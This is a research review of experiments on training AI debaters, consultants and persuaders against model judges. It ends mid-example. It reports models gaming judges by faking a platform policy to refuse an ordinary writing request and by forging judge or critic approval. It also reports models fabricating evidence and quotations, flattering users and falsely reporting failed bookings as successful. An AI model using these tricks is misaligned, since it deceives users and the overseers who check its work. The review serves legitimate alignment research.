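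Discussion was riskier among model judges. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with different assigned beliefs, 25% of minority judges changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8% of majority judges. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. The judges were mirroring one another, so a debater facing such a panel would need to win over only the initial majority, and the discussion would lead some of the others to switch.

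Without a consensus rule, 26% of minority judges with a true general belief gave up the correct answer, while 18% of those with a false belief adopted it. Requiring consensus reduced the panels' accuracy from 49% to 44%, mainly because panels with a well-informed majority got worse. Voting without discussion avoided this loss but produced no significant gain, and expanding the panels from three judges to seven did not help either.

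Diverse panels did better. When Carro and colleagues built seven-judge panels from different models and gave them different demographic descriptions, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. In panels of seven identical models, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%. Conformity also followed a different pattern in the diverse panels, where 28% of minority judges with a false belief moved to the correct answer and only 11% of those with a true belief abandoned it.

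The diverse panels differed in both their models and their demographic descriptions, so the experiment can't show which difference helped. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in diverse panels. They also withheld the judges' beliefs from the debaters, so none of the panels faced a debater who was trying to mirror their views.

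## What models learn when trained to persuade without an opponent

Experiments on judges show which cues could help a debater win, but not which ones a model would learn to use. Most experiments on that question train a single model without an opponent, as in consultancy. The behavior it learns is a baseline for debate training, and Kenton and colleagues trained a lone proposer for this purpose. So far, models have learned to invent authority and to agree with whoever rewards them. There is much less evidence on whether they learn to claim consensus.

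### Errors that became more convincing

Zhou trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on grade-school math problems. The model wrote four answers to each question and judged them itself, without seeing the correct answer. Training then made it more likely to write answers like the ones it had accepted. Zhou checked the results against an answer key not used in training.

After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but only 20% were correct, about the same as before. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and changed nothing else, the acceptance rate did not inflate.

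The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy is (1 − a)f − am, where a is the share of answers that are correct, f is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and m is the share of correct answers it rejects. If 20% of answers are correct and the judge accepts 91% of the wrong ones and rejects 4% of the correct ones, the gap is 0.8 × 0.91 − 0.2 × 0.04, or 72 points. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. Zhou kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, it was right 84% of the time before training, and the gap after training was only 9 points. Training against a fallible judge is therefore most harmful on questions the model usually gets wrong.

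The wrong answers that fooled the judge became shorter on average, with a tidy layout and faulty arithmetic. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a larger model, Gemma 3 12B, the judge's acceptance rate was inflated in three of five runs, and the answers in those runs grew longer. Zhou did not count appeals to authority or consensus. The shorter answers in the first experiment suggest that a model can learn to mislead a judge without adding much rhetoric.

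A panel of judges did not solve the problem, because the judges tended to accept the same plausible errors. Three judges from different model families unanimously accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. When Zhou used the panel's unanimous approval as the reward, the panel went from accepting 41% of wrong answers to accepting 73%.

The judge solved 93% of the problems when it worked alone, so it could have caught most of the errors. Had it worked independently, it would have accepted a wrong answer only when it made the same mistake, which would happen at most 7% of the time. But when Zhou showed it an answer and told it to solve the problem independently, it accepted 72% of the wrong answers. This isn't strictly deference, because nobody had vouched for those answers, but the judge was similarly accepting claims without assessing them. Making the judge write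 down its own answer before comparing the two cut the rate to 1.2%. This remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem, and on programming tasks it made the smallest judge slightly worse.

Zhou notes that these results concern a setting like consultancy, and that an opponent in a debate might point out the error.

### Invented authority

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned to claim authority. The experiment used general requests, many of which have no single correct answer. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, scored sample responses from 0 to 9, and smaller judges learned to imitate its scores. Liu and colleagues then trained other models to get high scores from the small judges and used gpt-oss-120b to check whether the responses had actually improved.

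Models trained against small judges that scored immediately eventually earned nearly perfect scores from the small judge while their scores from the large one fell, which is ordinary reward hacking. Models trained against small judges that reasoned before scoring earned high scores from both the small judge and the large one, which looked like success.

Liu and colleagues then inspected about 100 outputs from one of these models, based on Llama 3.1 8B. In one case, a user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The model replied that "platform policy" did not allow it to write text. It added a line marking the end of its response, praised its own refusal, and quoted an invented policy that banned essays and advice about habits. The large judge treated the policy as real, found nothing adversarial, and gave the refusal a 9. They found the same strategy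 throughout the outputs they inspected.

The invented policy is a claim of authority because it bases the refusal on the platform's standing. The false ending is closer to a planted instruction, since it can make the model's self-praise look like someone else's assessment. The two appeared together, so their separate effects are unknown, but the judge relied on the policy in its written reasoning.

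The trick worked even though the judge already had instructions to give a very poor score to any output designed to win a high one, and Liu and colleagues tried several stricter versions of those instructions without success. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where the 8B model scored 89.6% on creative writing and the far more capable Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. Models trained from two other starting points scored lower on the benchmark. A shorter experiment might have missed the strategy, because scores from the large judge rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster.

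In another version, the judge compared two responses and picked the better one. The trained model learned to invent extra requirements for the user's request and then satisfy them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own, which made the rival response look incomplete. This setup had no opponent to object, but in a debate an opponent could point out that the user never asked for these things.

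Models also learn to invent evidence. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Another model played the juror, and no defence lawyer replied. The reward depended on how far the prosecutor raised the juror's belief in guilt. When that belief started at 10%, the smaller prosecutor model raised it by 49 percentage points before training and 86 afterwards. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

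The model fabricated more often when trained against a more sceptical juror. It included false information in nearly 100% of trials after training against a juror whose belief started at 10%, compared with 73% for a juror whose belief started at 50%. Wei and colleagues tracked 11 kinds of misconduct, including impersonating an authority. The largest increases were in giving false information, misrepresenting real evidence, and pressuring the juror to change its belief. Logical arguments were also associated with larger shifts in belief, so honest persuasion could earn rewards too, but the reward did not distinguish it from misconduct.

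Wei and colleagues asked the prosecutor models whether claims the models had fabricated were true. Models that had trained for longer were worse at recognising their fabrications. This could be a problem for self-play debate, where the same model also plays the opponent that is supposed to catch the fabrications.

### A disputed result with human raters

An older experiment seemed to show that ordinary training on human preferences teaches models to mislead people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long texts and argue for its answers. A second model, which had learned to imitate human ratings, provided the reward. People then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right, with access to the text.

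With a reward model built for the task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%, while the model's accuracy barely changed. In a programming version, the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 30% to 48%. The model invented evidence before training too, but its inventions were more convincing afterwards. In an argument about free access to academic journals, it cited named researchers and precise economic figures that Wen and colleagues classed as fabricated. One rater agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

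Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward model never saw the texts the questions were about, and that the model in training saw only the beginning of each one. In 86% to 88% of cases, the beginning did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model in training could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, so the model could learn little except how to sound right.

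Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the question-answering experiments with the full texts, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. The reward hacking was also absent when they cut the texts short again but kept the other changes, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They did not repeat the human ratings or rerun the programming experiment, although they found that about 30% of its problem descriptions were cut short too. Wen and colleagues' raters were misled more often, but the size of the effect is probably a poor guide to normal training.

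The dispute matters for debate because debate judges often lack information too. Khan and colleagues' judges hadn't read the story either, but unlike Wen and colleagues' reward model, they had verified quotations and, in debates, an opposing debater's arguments.

### Dense facts and claims of consensus

The largest study of persuasion in people is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults took part, most of whom talked with a model meant to change their view on a political issue. The researchers then compared these participants' views with those of a control group.

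To train for persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues used about 56,000 earlier conversations to build a reward model that predicted how much each possible reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the system used best-of-N selection, sending the reply with the highest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates. With two open Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points, added about one factual claim per conversation, and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The persuasion gain was only about 0.6 points for commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike.

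Instructions had a similar effect. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. When told to provide facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, down from 78% with other instructions.

The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. In Wei and colleagues' trials, by contrast, false information was among the tactics most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief. One possible reason is that their juror was a model. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026)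 found that models prompted to play the person being persuaded do not change their beliefs the way people do.

A factual claim works as an argument on the merits only if the listener can check it. The conversations averaged nine minutes, too little time to check 25 claims, so participants had to take most of them on trust even when the model named no authority. In a debate, an opponent could challenge some of the claims but would have to choose which ones.

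One of the eight instructions directly tested claims of consensus by telling the model to show that other people, especially similar or important ones, agreed with its position. This instruction was at least 0.9 points less persuasive than the instruction to provide facts. But a statement such as "most doctors support this" can also count as a factual claim, so the two strategies may overlap.

This test can't show whether training would make claims of consensus more common. The reward model chose only between replies written under the same instruction, so it could not move the system towards the consensus strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted all factual claims together in their main analysis, without separating claims about what other people think.

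### Agreement with the user

A model can learn to mirror the views of the person rewarding it if it has some information about them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users. When users asked political questions, the model inferred their opinions from the wording and learned to agree strongly, even when those opinions were extreme. It had often agreed with users before training, much as untrained debaters readily take the side of a judge whose views they know.

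In another setting, users talked to the model as if it were a therapist, and some rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) did not change. An average across many judges could hide mirroring in the same way.

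A third setting, ticket booking, involved a clear matter of fact rather than political opinion. When a booking failed, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking model stopped lying but began talking users out of booking.

All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues designed some of them to reward bad behaviour, but a similar problem has since appeared in a real product. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when the preferences in training data bias a model's reward and cause its behaviour to drift towards agreement.

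Mirroring a person's wording seems to help much less than agreeing with their conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and sometimes details such as age and political party. This increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. An instruction to appeal to the participant's moral values was less persuasive than the basic instruction. But the researchers had assigned each model a position, so it couldn't mirror the participant by taking their side, as Williams and colleagues' model learned to do.

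Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the particular annotator who will rate it, so it can exploit only the weaknesses annotators share. A model trained against a single model judge can also exploit weaknesses specific to that judge.

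## What debaters learn when trained against a model judge

Only a few experiments have trained models on debate verdicts. None counted how often models claimed expert consensus, but several found models winning in other ways without giving a reason. In the closest case, a model arguing alone learned to write that the judge and a critic had already approved its answer. It did this less when a real critic took part, but the critic learned to bluff when the judge was weak.

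### An early result with quotations

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model to debate, with a version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The questions were about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. They had first retrained the judge on human verdicts, partly because the standard version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. At each turn, the debater wrote two speeches for the same side, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in that side at the end.

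With training, the debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training also made consultants more persuasive, but it did not improve the judge's accuracy. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while trained consultants quoted about 70% fewer, a barely significant drop. By the end of training, 98% of what consultants quoted in their second speech repeated quotes from their first.

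The consultants also seem to have learned what worked on their training judge in particular. Across versions of the consultant, win rates with that judge and with an ordinary GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.98 for debaters.

Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported assertion looks weaker next to an opponent's evidence. They found little sign that rebuttals mattered, since the judge was just as accurate when neither debater could reply to the other.

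However, more quotations don't guarantee better evidence. In a published debate about why a family is travelling through space, one debater wrote that the story "explicitly stated" a missionary purpose. The quotation it gave was genuine, but it was a character's remark about having as many babies as they want. A judge that gives credit for quotations without reading them closely would teach debaters to add quotations whether or not they support the claim.

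### How Google DeepMind trained its debaters

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more demanding experiment in August 2026. It used problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. One model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both proposer and critic. The proposer reasoned privately before writing a solution, and the critic replied in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then cast its eight votes on whether the final answer was correct. The proposer's reward, r, was its share of the votes, and the critic's was 1 − r.

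The judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The debaters' model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so a weaker model was judging a stronger one for most of the training.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other kinds of training. In the first, a baseline, the proposer worked alone and the judge saw only its solution. In the second, an answer key replaced the judge, which gave a rough upper limit on what better judging could achieve.

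Reward alone can't reveal judge hacking, because it rises both when solutions improve and when the judge becomes easier to fool. The researchers therefore checked the judge's votes against the answer key, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP counts the correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts, and FN the correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose votes are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

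The next table applies the formula to three imaginary judges, each of whom sees 700 correct solutions and 300 wrong ones.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 650 | 60 | 89% | 0.74 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 690 | 240 | 75% | 0.33 |
| Fooled by the critic | 300 | 10 | 59% | 0.39 |

A judge that accepted everything would be right 70% of the time here, so an accuracy of 75% is only five points better. The MCC falls sharply if the judge starts to accept too much or reject too much. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking in their experiment as a fall in the judge's MCC during training.

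### Accuracy with and without a critic

When the proposer worked alone, its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC steadily fell. The proposer's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, the judge's MCC held steady for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy reached 74.7% and levelled off. A proposer trained on the answer key reached 77.3%.

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key:

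(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

This percentage is imprecise because both differences are small. The answer-key figure comes from one run, and the lower end of its 95% interval is 75.85%. If that were the true figure, the same 2.11-point gain would close about 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues also warn that their statistics treat several attempts at the same problem as independent, which overstates the certainty that debate has the higher peak.

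The levelling off is more useful than the two extra points. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that gets worse after its peak is dangerous even if the peak is high.

Slower training may explain part of this stability. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. A lone proposer learning at that pace might also have taken longer to start hacking the judge. Slower training does not explain the higher peak as easily.

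### Invented approval

The lone proposer learned to impress the judge by taking mathematical shortcuts, using authoritative language, and sometimes declaring the problem flawed. It also inserted fake comments from the judge or the critic approving its solution. This impersonation occurred in about 90% of outputs by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%.

The judge became less careful over the same period. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it tended to repeat the proposer's steps and accept unjustified claims.

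The full transcript of the letter-typing problem shows the extent of this. During the day, the boss puts nine letters on a pile in numerical order, and the secretary types from the top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the remaining letters.

The proposer reasoned that any selection of letters 1 to 7 could still be in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 selections, and that the secretary would type letter 9 first and then the others from the top down. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or letter 9 may arrive in the afternoon, after some of the others have been typed. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the order or be absent, so there are k + 2 possibilities. The total over all 128 selections is 704.

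After reaching 128, the proposer wrote a long passage in the names of Bob, the critic, and the judge. In it, Bob appeared to approve five steps in a row, and the judge seemed to find the logic clean. The passage also included the words "Correct, logical, consumable. Success." It then broke down into repeated remarks about being rewarded before the proposer gave the final answer.

The real judge called the reasoning sound and voted for the proposer. In its summary, the judge wrote that the secretary typed letter 9 last, although the proposer had put it first. The judge evidently had not followed the solution closely enough to notice the difference, even though the solution's mistake was the position of letter 9.

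These passages come close to an assertion of consensus, because they present the answer as already approved by the two readers meant to check it. The judge's instructions stated that no critic was present, so the judge had enough information to detect that the critic's approval was invented.

The resemblance is limited because "Experts agree" appeals to people outside the debate, while the proposer appealed to characters from its own prompt. The prompt contained a warning about an opponent called Bob and a less capable judge, and an instruction to make the reasoning "exceptionally legible", a phrase that reappears in the transcript. The habit may therefore have begun as private planning that ended up in the visible answer.

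The authoritative language in the transcript is a matter of style, since the proposer expressed great confidence but claimed no credentials.

Kenton and colleagues report that these behaviours coincided with high rewards for wrong answers, but the proposer was changing in several ways at once. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the invented approval by deleting it from finished solutions and asking the judge to vote again. If the proposer then won less often, the judge's deference would have been unjustified, because almost every output from late in training contained such a passage, whether its answer was right or wrong.

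### What the critic learned

With a critic present, the proposer's late solutions did not contain the kind of hacking seen in the baseline, though the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. One likely reason for the change is that the proposer gains little by writing that the critic has found no flaws when the real critic is about to list some.

The critic developed two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or not justified, which the judge found convincing. It also objected to ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real, which occasionally won votes but rarely a majority.

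In most runs, the critic's prompt instructed it to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but the reward overrode the instruction, and by the end the critic rarely conceded that a solution was correct. A second version of the prompt, which asked for the strongest evidence against the solution, led to the same behaviour.

Some of the critiques were excellent arguments on the merits. In one problem, the proposer had to minimise an expression involving three positive numbers. It found a lower limit of about 3.62 for an intermediate quantity and assumed that the numbers could reach it. The critic replied that at this limit the relevant cubic equation has only one real root, when the problem needs three. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed, and rejected the solution. (The proposer's answer was about 15.86, and the true minimum is about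 15.97.)

The critic also made up objections when it had no good ones. It claimed that one correct solution contradicted itself on a special case, but the judge checked that case, found no contradiction and voted for the proposer.

The judge in these examples could reason at length. Kenton and colleagues also tested it with its private reasoning turned off and its answer limited to fewer than fifty words. The lone proposer again learned impersonation. In debate, the critic mainly bluffed, using bold type and capital letters for emphasis. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely said that the proposer had misread the problem, and it easily swayed the judge.

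An invented quotation from the solution is easy to detect, because the judge has the solution in front of it. When the lie works, the judge has accepted the quotation without checking it, so judges can defer to critics even on points that take seconds to verify.

Letting the proposer reply helped the weakened judge, but the replies weren't always good arguments. The proposer also learned to write in capital letters and to accuse the critic of misconduct. In one debate, the critic vaguely asked the judge to examine a calculus step. The proposer restated the calculation, called it "standard and correct" and dismissed the objection as baseless. The solution was right and the judge accepted it, but a proposer with a wrong solution could write much the same reply.

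Even the stronger judge failed when critiques could be any length. In preliminary runs, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for longer text, and they think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

### A critic that agrees before it attacks

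Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment in which the critic increasingly exploited the judge. In that experiment, the debaters were Qwen models with about 30 billion parameters, and the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They debated problems from a standard competition mathematics set, taking two or four turns in total.

The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, often calling correct solutions incomplete or inadequate. In the four-turn version, it learned to say in its first critique that the solution appeared correct, then declare it wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

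After about 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy in the four-turn debates fell sharply, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. When the judge was the same kind of Qwen model as the debaters, the same thing happened, but more slowly and to a lesser degree.

The critic's first message looks like a concession, but once training has taught the critic to agree first and attack later, its agreement is not evidence that the other side is right. A judge could also mistake the reversal for a fair-minded reader's honest change of mind.

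Yet the proposer's solutions kept improving. With the Llama judge, their accuracy ended up higher than when the proposer trained alone, though lower than with an answer key. With the Qwen judge, the methods did about equally well. Each result comes from a single run, so the differences could be due to chance. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, which they think is why the other team limited how long it could reason.

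### How a worse judge can still teach the proposer

Solutions improved even though the judge was getting worse, because the proposer learns from differences in reward. It can improve as long as correct solutions win more often than wrong ones, even if both usually lose.

Suppose 80% of solutions are correct. Without a critic, a judge accepts 95% of the correct ones and 85% of the wrong ones. With a harsh critic, it accepts only 20% of the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy falls from 79% to 36%, but the training signal improves, because being correct now raises a solution's chance of acceptance by 19 percentage points instead of 10.

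This can't continue forever, because if the critic learns to win every debate, the proposer earns the same reward for right and wrong solutions and so learns nothing from the verdicts.

Arcadia Alignment found a similar benefit with best-of-N selection. It used 28 programming problems, grid puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 replies to each critique. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the results.

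Without a critic, picking the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on the programming problems but raised it by about 20 points on the puzzles. Adding a critic prevented the loss on the programming problems and reduced judge hacking on the Lean proofs. Letting the proposer reply improved accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

Most of the benefit came from having a critic at all. Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones produced no significant gain, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, debate with a critic that didn't learn did no better than the lone proposer. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

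Reinforcement learning could explain the disagreement, since it can teach the proposer a trick that beats an unchanging critic on every problem. In another test, Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size. When trained with an answer key, the proposer did much better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones, but this gap was much smaller when it was trained with a judge. They infer that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does. A trick such as claiming that "experts agree" would presumably carry over just as easily, since it fits any question.

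One of Arcadia Alignment's examples also shows how hard it can be to tell an argument on the merits from a claim the judge takes on trust. A program had to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point in a star-shaped network, and it used a wrong formula. One critique called the formula "almost certainly wrong" but kept finding cases where it seemed to work, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique considered a centre with two neighbours, for which the formula gives 6, and said the right answer was 4, after which the judge's estimate fell to 0%.

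The formula is wrong, but so is the critique, because the right answer is 5. The walk reaches one neighbour in one step and then needs four more, on average, to reach the other. The weaker critique used the same case and wrongly gave the answer as 6. The judge reached the right verdict by accepting a false statement. It had to reply with a single word and had no room to work anything out, so it may have accepted the second critique simply because the number was specific.

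### A protocol that the models barely learned

A new protocol, prover-estimator debate, might give the critic less opportunity to bluff. Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on it in *When Debate Fails*. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a smaller claim for which it predicts the estimate is badly wrong, and the process repeats until the claim is simple enough for a trusted judge to check.

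According to the paper's abstract, the models came to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. But in the detailed results, the prover's outputs barely differed from the untrained model's, and its average reward stayed negative or close to zero. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator assigned each a probability near 50%.

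Guan and Hou's results are weak evidence about exploitation because the prover barely learned anything. They mainly used a model with one billion parameters, trained for up to 100 rounds, and models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, but small models, short debates and unreliable checks at the final step could explain it just as well.

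### Whether a dishonest critic does any harm

Kenton and colleagues plan to deploy only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible whatever the facts. On this view, the critic may lie, because its only job is to pressure the proposer.

Their results give this view some support. In one run, they told both debaters to deceive a weakened judge. The proposer soon stopped following the instruction and solved the problems properly, apparently because that was the easier way to win. The critic kept claiming arithmetic errors that didn't exist, and the judge accepted those claims. Even so, the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in debates without the instruction.

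The defence works if the critic's tricks hurt right and wrong answers about equally. Suppose, in a version of the small one-cue model, that the proposer wins 73% of the time with a correct answer and 27% with a wrong one when the critic argues only on the merits. If the critic adds a false claim of consensus with a strength of 1.5 every time, these chances fall to 38% and 8%, so the proposer still does much better by being correct.

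But a claim of expert consensus may hurt some answers more than others. Suppose experts favour the wrong answer, so the judge believes the critic's claim only when it attacks the correct one. The proposer then wins 38% of the time with the correct answer and 27% with the wrong one. If the judge's deference rises from 1.5 to 2.5, the proposer's win rate with the correct answer falls to 18%, and training favours the wrong answer. The deployed answer would then be wrong because of the critic's appeal to consensus, even if the proposer never made one.

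Sharing one model between the two roles creates another risk, because the model that writes the deployed answer has also been rewarded for inventing quotations as a critic. Kenton and colleagues worry elsewhere in the same post that rewarding bad behaviour during training could make a model worse in general. They don't report whether the critic's dishonesty affected the model outside debates. Training the critic as a separate model would reduce this risk but double the memory needed for the models.

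The critic's honesty also matters after training if developers sometimes run the full debate on a deployed model's work to catch bad behaviour, as Kenton and colleagues suggest. A critic that attacks everything would raise so many false alarms that developers would learn little from its objections.

Even in training, a lying critic makes the judge's job harder. The researchers acknowledge that their word limit on critiques may also cut out explanations of subtle errors. When they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, according to the answer key, the critic improved only slowly. The same model learned to classify solutions accurately when its reward depended directly on its own assessment, so it could recognise the truth much more easily than it could persuade this judge of it.

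### What mathematics leaves out

Mathematics suits these experiments because the answers are easy to check, but it gives debaters little reason to claim expert consensus. Experts have no known opinion on the answer to a new competition problem, the judge can often solve the problem itself, and Kenton and colleagues told the judge to reject advanced results that the proposer cited without proof. The behaviours they describe don't include claiming that "experts agree", but we can therefore infer little from this about medicine or economics, where a judge often has to rely on experts.

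The impersonation is still a warning. In a subject with no obvious authorities to cite, the lone proposer borrowed the authority of the only two other participants its prompt mentioned. On a medical question, it could cite doctors, regulators and published guidelines, and some of those claims would be true. A critic would then need to know the field to expose the false ones.

The experiments also provide very little evidence about mirroring. A judge rarely has an opinion about the answer to a mathematics problem before reading the solution. The critic also can't choose a side to please the judge, because it gets a higher reward only when the judge rejects the solution.

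Kenton and colleagues expect sycophantic and plausible-sounding arguments to be much harder for a judge to recognise on subjective questions. For these questions, they suggest training against a small judge and using a stronger one, kept out of training, in place of an answer key. But if the stronger judge defers to the same cues, it will approve the same bad answers. This has already happened without an opposing debater. Liu and colleagues' trained model invented a platform policy, and the large judge they used as a check accepted it as real.

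## Safeguards in the debate rules and on the judge's side

Developers can respond to judge hacking by restricting what debaters do or by changing how the judge decides. Most known safeguards block only one or two of the three moves, and some make another move easier. Researchers use several of them routinely but have seldom run the same debate with and without one, so it is often unclear how much a safeguard helps.

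### Requiring self-contained arguments

Kenton and colleagues told their judge to reject solutions that cite advanced outside results without proof. This rule removes one of the easiest ways for a debater to claim authority. In mathematics it also excludes many claims of consensus, since "experts accept this theorem" is not a proof.

The rule has gaps, however. It appears in the judge's instructions but not in the proposer's ordinary prompt, so the proposer could discover it only by losing votes. The judge also decides which results count as standard, and a weak judge may reject a textbook theorem or accept an invented one.

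More importantly, the rule applies only to the proposer. When a critic cites an unproved theorem to attack a solution, the judge has only a general instruction to assess the critique carefully. A critic could claim, without breaking any rule, that specialists abandoned the proposer's method long ago. A fairer rule would require the judge to disregard any claim from either side whose only support lies outside the transcript.

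The rule doesn't cover mirroring, and it misses some claims of authority. The lone proposer learned to invent approval from the judge and the critic while the rule was in force, which the rule didn't prohibit because it isn't a citation of an outside result. All the published judge prompts contain the rule, so the experiments can't show how often proposers would have cited false theorems without it.

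### Letting a program check quotations

Verified quotation lets debaters use outside evidence without asking the judge to take their word for it. Michael and colleagues ran debates between people in which each speech could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of certified quotations from the story. The debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, but the judges still usually found the right answer.

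Khan and colleagues used software that labelled quotations as verified or unverified. They tested how much the quotations contribute, using GPT-4 Turbo as both debater and judge. The judge was less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote than when they could do both, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was most accurate when debaters could only quote. Free text therefore helps dishonest debaters even when quotations are available, but the researchers kept it because it makes debates more natural for people to read.

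The labels work only if the judge follows them. Khan and colleagues told their judges to trust only verified quotations, but found that model judges sometimes believed unverified ones. Kenton and colleagues adapted that instruction in 2024. A stricter program could delete any quotation that fails the check before the judge sees it. The program could also compare a critic's quotations with the proposer's solution, which would catch the kind of invented quotation that fooled Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge.

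The main drawback is that some true answers are hard to prove by quoting. Khan and colleagues found this problem in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, and in 14% the correct answer required a large inference beyond the text. The honest debater chose quotations poorly in 67%, but more skilful debaters could avoid that.

Verifying quotations also proves less when the debate is about the real world rather than a story. A story determines its own events, so a genuine quotation can settle what happens in it, whereas one from a news article settles only what the article says. The debaters in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment cited real reference sources, and the judges still had to decide how far to trust those sources.

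### A real consensus under both rules

Suppose the question is whether aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has any solutions in positive whole numbers when n is a whole number greater than 2. (It does when n is 2, since 3² + 4² = 5².) Debater A correctly says no: "Experts agree that this is impossible, and Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s." Debater B says yes: "3987¹² + 4365¹² = 4472¹². Try it on a calculator." The two sides of B's equation have the same first ten digits, so many calculators will seem to confirm it.

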